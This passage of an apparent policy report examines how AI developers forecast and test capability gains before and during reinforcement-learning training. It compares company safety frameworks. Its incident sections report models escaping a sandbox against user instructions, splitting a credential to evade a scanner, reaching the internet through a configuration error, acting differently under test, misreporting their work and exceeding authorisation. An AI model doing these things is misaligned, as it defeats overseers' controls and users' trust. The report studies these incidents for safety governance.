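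A measured score of zero has no finite log-odds, so the developer has to substitute an upper confidence bound. The original Kimi model passed none of 66 tasks on Terminal-Bench 4, which is consistent with a true pass rate of up to 4.4%. Using that bound as the starting score is the cautious choice when estimating a ceiling on the score after training. The developer should not use it to estimate the shift from an earlier run, because a higher assumed start makes the improvement look smaller.

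### Changes that break a forecast

Forecasts are based on the assumption that the next run will resemble earlier ones. A run with a new training method is an exception, since changing the numerical precision alone moved one of Khatri's ceilings by 9 points. The reward also matters, because *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that rewarding agents for progress as well as the outcome helped as much as having 1.4 to 2.1 times as many trajectories.

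New data can change the size of a gain or turn it into a loss. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Cheng's mathematics collection increased the share of competitive programming problems that the model solved in one attempt from 25.8% to 31.6%, but reduced the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 63.7% to 60.5%. One problem that only the original model could solve had been fairly easy for it, with 375 correct attempts. After training on mathematics and code, every program the model wrote for that problem was too slow. The agent study is somewhat more encouraging, because varied environments improved results more steeply than extra trajectories in all 21 settings. However, the rates differed between settings, so a rate measured in one may not apply to another.

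Longer tasks can make a forecast too high or too low. Peng and colleagues cite a software benchmark on which agents scored about 80% or more when they began each milestone from a clean copy of the code, but at most 38% when they had to continue from their own earlier work. A ceiling based on the separate milestones would have been too high, which is a safe error. But training that helped agents cope with their own earlier changes could double the score on long tasks while barely changing it on short ones, so a forecast of the gain based on short tasks could be too low.

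Using more computation after training can matter as much as the training itself. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts. If the user can recognise the successful attempt, this is a shift of about 2.3 in log-odds, nearly twice the shift on the office tasks. Meta already offers extra computation of this kind in its Contemplating mode, which has several agents reason in parallel.

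A saturated test can hide a gain that would be obvious on harder tasks. At 95%, a shift of 1.23 adds only 3.5 points, which could easily look like an S-curve levelling off. The model may still be improving quickly on tasks the benchmark doesn't contain. Switching to a harder benchmark makes progress measurable again, but the old curve is little help in predicting scores on the new test.

### Testing more often

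The best defence of evaluation before training is that a developer can test the model, train for a short time and test again, so that each forecast covers only the next interval. Suppose a run will raise the model's score by a total of 1.23 in log-odds and the danger threshold is 50%. With one test at the start, the developer must require a score below 23%. If the gain comes in four equal steps with a test before each, the developer can continue training as long as the score is below about 42%.

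Gains rarely come in equal steps. On the fitted curve for Khatri's largest run, about 80% of the total gain comes in the first quarter of the compute. Four equally spaced tests would therefore leave most of the uncertainty in the first interval, when the developer has the least data for a forecast. Tests should be closer together at the start, after any change in the data or method, and between SFT and RL. They also have to cover abilities outside the training tasks.

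Measurement error limits how small the margin can be. If a model's true success rate is 42%, a test with 100 tasks will often give a score several points lower. The margin has to include about 8 points to cover that error with 95% confidence, which is the entire margin in the four-step example. With 731 tasks, the size of SWE-Bench Pro, it has to include about 3. More frequent testing therefore also requires large tests, which could use a substantial part of a small training run's budget.

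## How developers use evaluations before and during training

Company policies schedule repeated tests of a model by the amount of computation spent on training, by the calendar, or by a stage of development such as release. A developer that tests before a training run can still cancel the run, but by the time of a pre-release test the model already exists. During the run, the developer can test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training.

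Several policies measure training in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, so a method that gets the same result from half the computation counts as doubling the compute. The last row of the table covers the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Policy | When tests are due | Margin | Can a result stop training? |
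|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Every doubling of effective compute | No fixed size | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Before deployment, and at a chosen checkpoint if forecasts justify it | No fixed size | Yes, at the Critical level |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Sixfold in effective compute | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A fourfold increase, or six months of improvements after pretraining | Informal forecasts of gains before the next test | Yes |
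| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Every sixfold increase, and every three months of progress in fine-tuning | Alert thresholds below the danger level | Yes, if safeguards are inadequate |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | At points the developer sets in advance | Required, but the developer chooses its size | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable |

### Triggers based on computation and time

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had the shortest interval between evaluations. The company planned to fine-tune copies of a model for dangerous abilities and test them with and without safeguards, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. The framework also had one threshold for deployment and another for further training, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*.

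Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set a longer interval between tests but a clearer margin. The company aimed for a model that passed a test to stay below the danger level until its effective compute had grown sixfold. The next test came at fourfold growth, so training could continue during that test as long as effective compute grew by no more than another 50% before the results arrived.

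The intervals rested on little evidence. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* notes that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. Its author infers that the risk from a model could change within a threefold increase or less, and so prefers OpenAI's interval, a doubling, to Anthropic's. One example can't show that a doubling is short enough for every dangerous ability, but it is a fair objection to longer intervals.

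Compute is an especially poor trigger for new evaluations during further training. A rule based on hardware use alone would have missed DeepSeek's RL for R1, which took little compute compared with pretraining. The office run shows the same problem. If ten times more pretraining raises the log-odds of success by 1, the run's gain on held-out office tasks was equivalent to using about 17 times the pretraining compute, and its gain in coding to using about twice as much. A developer could count these gains as an increase in effective compute, but would first have to measure them by running the test that the trigger was supposed to prompt.

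Triggers based on time partly fill this gap, because they apply however little compute the training uses. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six. It also began to require informal forecasts of how much training and better elicitation would raise the results before the next full round of tests. Such forecasts are the right basis for setting a margin, though informal ones are hard to check afterwards.

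Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on February 24, 2026, and reorganised it around Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. Earlier versions committed the company to pause training if it could not meet the required safeguards. The same month, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company can still stop training after a worrying test result, but the decision now depends partly on how far ahead it is.

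According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in late 2026 that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. They would base the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations.

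Perplexity changes gradually, which is an advantage, but it would be a weak trigger for the kind of training in this report. InfoCom cites OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as acknowledging that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. RL on office tasks could make a model much better at long work while barely changing how well it predicts ordinary text. The "other evaluations" would have to detect most of that gain.

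### Triggers based on the stage of development

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no compute interval for evaluations. OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning let it build better models with less training than before, which may be one reason. OpenAI now tests models mainly before deployment. It also selects a checkpoint for testing during development if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

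Testing during training therefore depends on a forecast. If the company expects a run to raise a dangerous ability, it will probably test for that ability during the run. Unexpected gains from far transfer are the changes most likely to go untested until the run is over.

A footnote in the framework has a similar weakness. If a model is below the High capability threshold, OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for models fine-tuned from it, unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. A team that expects office training to improve only office work may have no reason to suspect a significant rise in other capabilities. The framework also covers updates with unexpectedly large increases in capability, but only after someone has measured the increase.

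The level above High is called Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. High requires safeguards before deployment, and Critical also requires them during development. OpenAI commits to halt further development at the Critical level until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes the standard itself, and its leadership decides whether a model meets it, although the board can reverse the decision.

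OpenAI's framework sensibly describes any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. But OpenAI designs its tests to approximate what an attacker could get from the model it is about to deploy, and includes fine-tuning when it plans to release the weights. The tests don't estimate what OpenAI's own next training run could add. That run may use far more data and compute than any attacker has.

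OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the EU Code and California's law on frontier AI, mentions "appropriate safety margins". Its example is treating a model as having crossed a threshold when tests cannot rule that out. This helps when a result is close to the threshold, but it does not account for a model that is clearly below the threshold now and could cross it after another round of RL.

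The same document lets OpenAI approve a model for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable, but the company must then record the foreseeable conditions under which that judgement might no longer hold. OpenAI could list a new training run as one of those conditions, so that test results for the current model would be valid only until that run. The EU Code allows this approach because developers can set their testing points by compute, time or stage, though they can also choose points that are too far apart.

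Google DeepMind handles the gap between tests with alert thresholds, which a model should reach before it becomes dangerous. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of policies from 2025, quotes the company's rule that corporate bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review the response when a model reaches a threshold. The company may pause further development if it lacks adequate safeguards. An alert threshold works only if the model's capability gain between two tests is smaller than the distance between the threshold and the dangerous level.

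METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined three developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that all three set conditions for halting development and that the policies typically schedule tests before deployment, during training and after deployment. The policies differ less on whether to test during training than on what prompts those tests and who decides whether to stop.

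### Failures that OpenAI's tests had missed

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 20, 2026) describes problems with an internal model that the company had trained to work for long periods. In one case, users told the model to post its results only to Slack, a messaging service, but it followed the benchmark's instructions, which asked for a submission on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then made the submission.

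In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it for using a login credential, it split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured failures of this kind. The company paused internal access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks. It then restored limited access.

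These incidents are failures of behaviour (what a model does when it has a choice), as distinct from capability (what it can do if it tries). OpenAI had not published an upper bound on the model's ability to escape a sandbox, so the incidents don't show that such a bound failed. Even a correct upper bound on a model's hacking ability would not show that the model would follow instructions about where to post its results.

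However, the behaviour was also evidence of greater capability, because earlier models had given up on the GitHub submission and this one kept trying until it found a way out. A ten-minute test would have missed this ability, which took an hour to appear. Longer tests would help detect both misbehaviour and capabilities, since they give a model more time to show them.

Behavioural tests can mislead because a model may act differently when it recognises a test. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The results were less reliable as estimates of how often a model would misbehave, but they were still useful for comparing models, because models that did better in the tests tended to do better in use.

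### The August hold on a large training run

On August 7, OpenAI announced that Astra, a model still in development, had done well enough in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. The tests detected the ability before release, but after training had produced it.

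OpenAI had also been dealing with a July incident in which agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI gave both the incident and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down. It had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold while it carried out smaller training runs and evaluations.

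That hold is a clear example of evaluation before training. But the smaller runs were meant to assess behaviour, check safeguards and gather evidence that the models would act as intended. OpenAI did not claim that the model would still be below a particular capability level after the large run. In cybersecurity, its framework had no level above Critical that could have served as such a limit.

The other two areas the framework tracks, biology/chemistry and AI self-improvement, still had higher levels to avoid. A large RL run for a strong coding agent could plausibly raise the level in both, since research also involves long tasks and tool use. The August post does not describe using the smaller runs to forecast either, which is its most important omission on the question of far transfer.

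Behaviour in a small run may also be a poor guide to behaviour in a large one. The model in the July report caused trouble partly because it was more persistent than earlier models, and a short run may not produce that persistence. Finding a problem in a small run is valuable and takes little compute, but finding none is much weaker evidence about what the large run will produce.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It announced the restart on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026), where it also reported its conclusion that Astra had reached the Critical level. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. OpenAI based the restart on its judgment that its safeguards were now sufficient, rather than on an inability argument.

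The same post shows why evidence on capability has to be separate from evidence on behaviour. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, a widely used program for running JavaScript. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

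OpenAI then tested whether the models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra was therefore more capable than its predecessor and better behaved on this measure. Capability tests alone would not have shown the improvement in behaviour, and a developer that looked only at behaviour could have concluded that the risk had fallen.

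OpenAI's 2025 framework anticipated a situation like this, but not in detail. It said the company expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On August 18, eleven days after OpenAI first could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, it still described the update as future work. It was therefore writing the rules for continuing while deciding whether to continue, though it did slow down, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research".

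### Safety cases and reviews at each stage

A second stop followed within weeks. On September 20, a model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* says that training resumed on October 1, with the models disconnected from the internet. Behaviour during training again prompted the stop, and no earlier capability score would have given the reason for it.

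On September 28, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. The requirement would apply to RL training, the stage this report covers, and to both starting and continuing a run.

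The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for training models to behave as intended, containing them and monitoring them. The guidelines cover RL training, not deployment. They could make a capable model safer to train, but they don't limit how capable it becomes. A developer following them could still find at the end of a run that the model needs much stronger safeguards than planned.

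The company also dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra at about this time. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that OpenAI did so because the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and more often went beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through more RL and use it for later models in the GPT-6 family.

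A test before release can therefore also be a test before the next round of training. OpenAI had learned how one version of the model behaved, and it planned to train the same base model again. The results would help it choose what to change in the next run, but they would not necessarily predict the outcome, since the new run could use different data and rewards. Less than a month had passed since the release of GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, several rounds of training could fit between tests six months apart.

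By November, OpenAI had extended its checks across the whole development process. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on November 18, divides the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model can move to the next stage. According to The Insider, any research task in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety justification. Because a review between stages comes after the training in the earlier stage, a forecast of capability would have to go in the safety justification for the training task.

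Outside organisations also began to examine training. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can access checkpoints and training data where their work requires it, and that METR will assess alignment and monitoring for OpenAI's largest RL run. The assessments it describes all concern behaviour and oversight, but the same access could let an outside group record a capability forecast at one checkpoint and compare it with the result at the next.

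### Published forecasts and their outcomes

A record comparing forecasts made before training with the results would show how much to trust a developer's margins. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's HumanEval score is a partial example, but the company registered it during training, and it provides little evidence about whether RL on one family of tasks will raise a dangerous ability in another.

OpenAI's August 18 and September 1 posts on Astra contain no prediction of its cybersecurity scores that was made before training. They show that the company found a Critical capability and responded, but not whether it expected the result. OpenAI's forecasts for the next run would deserve some weight if it had predicted this gain accurately, but the run would need a much larger safety margin if the gain was a surprise.

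The EU Code requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their existing models has reached. Anyone with access to the estimate could later compare it with the actual date. A forecast for a particular run would be more useful still if it named the benchmark, the test conditions and a score range, and covered some abilities outside the training tasks. Publishing the details of a test of dangerous abilities could help attackers, but a developer could give the forecast to an outside assessor before the run and release a summary afterwards.

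### Testing before a run or during it

The main advantage of testing before a run is that the developer can still decide not to train, change the data, shorten the run or wait for better safeguards. Nobody can steal or misuse a model that hasn't been trained. But the decision depends on predicting how much the training will improve the model's abilities, including those it isn't meant to improve. A developer that allows for every plausible gain will hold back some runs that would have been harmless.

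Testing checkpoints during training relies less on prediction than testing before training, because a coding test partway through a training run on office tasks can detect a gain in coding ability whatever caused it. Similarly, OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment across RL steps to help decide whether to continue or modify a run. But a checkpoint test can find a dangerous ability only after the model has acquired it, so the developer needs adequate security from the start.

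The direct cost of testing is probably small compared with the cost of a frontier training run. A full set of agent benchmarks costs more than $100,000, so testing four checkpoints would cost more than $400,000. The delay could be a bigger problem. If a run takes 40 days and a full set of tests takes five, stopping the run to test four checkpoints would add 20 days.

The developer could keep training during the tests, but each result would then be five days out of date. This delay is riskiest at the start of training. On the curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to their largest run, about 57% of the total gain came in the first eighth of the compute. A developer that began training while still testing the original model could have more than half of the gain before it saw the first result. It makes sense to finish the initial tests before training starts, and to use a shorter set of tests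 at the early checkpoints.

A mandatory wait can also change how many checkpoints developers test. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, LessWrong contributor annawang (2026) proposes that companies wait a fixed number of days before using a new checkpoint internally for anything but safety tests. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Companies could keep training the checkpoint during the wait. If training were blocked too, developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and they would accumulate untried improvements to apply all at once later.

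The proposal gives testers time without delaying the whole run, but it can't prevent the next stage of training from creating a dangerous ability. A reasonable compromise would be to block training only when a result came within a set distance of a threshold. Developers would then have little reason to avoid routine tests, and only the runs closest to a threshold would be delayed.

Some critics think that waiting for test results means acting too late. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares it to braking only when a car is close to a cliff. He mainly criticises a system in which auditors block deployment if they find a company's safety case unconvincing. He argues that rivals could steal the methods for building a dangerous model even if the company never deployed it, and that commercial pressure would favour weak safety cases. He would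 prefer fixed limits for now, such as a ban on using models from the past six months for AI research.

Testing before training answers part of this objection, because it can stop a company from building the dangerous model. It doesn't address stolen methods, and it makes the problem of weak evidence worse, because predicting a future model is harder than testing an existing one. Fixed limits avoid that problem but delay harmless work, and Westover acknowledges that safety cases could also lead to overly long pauses. A company can also slow down without waiting for a test result. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision the company described as independent of any safety incident.
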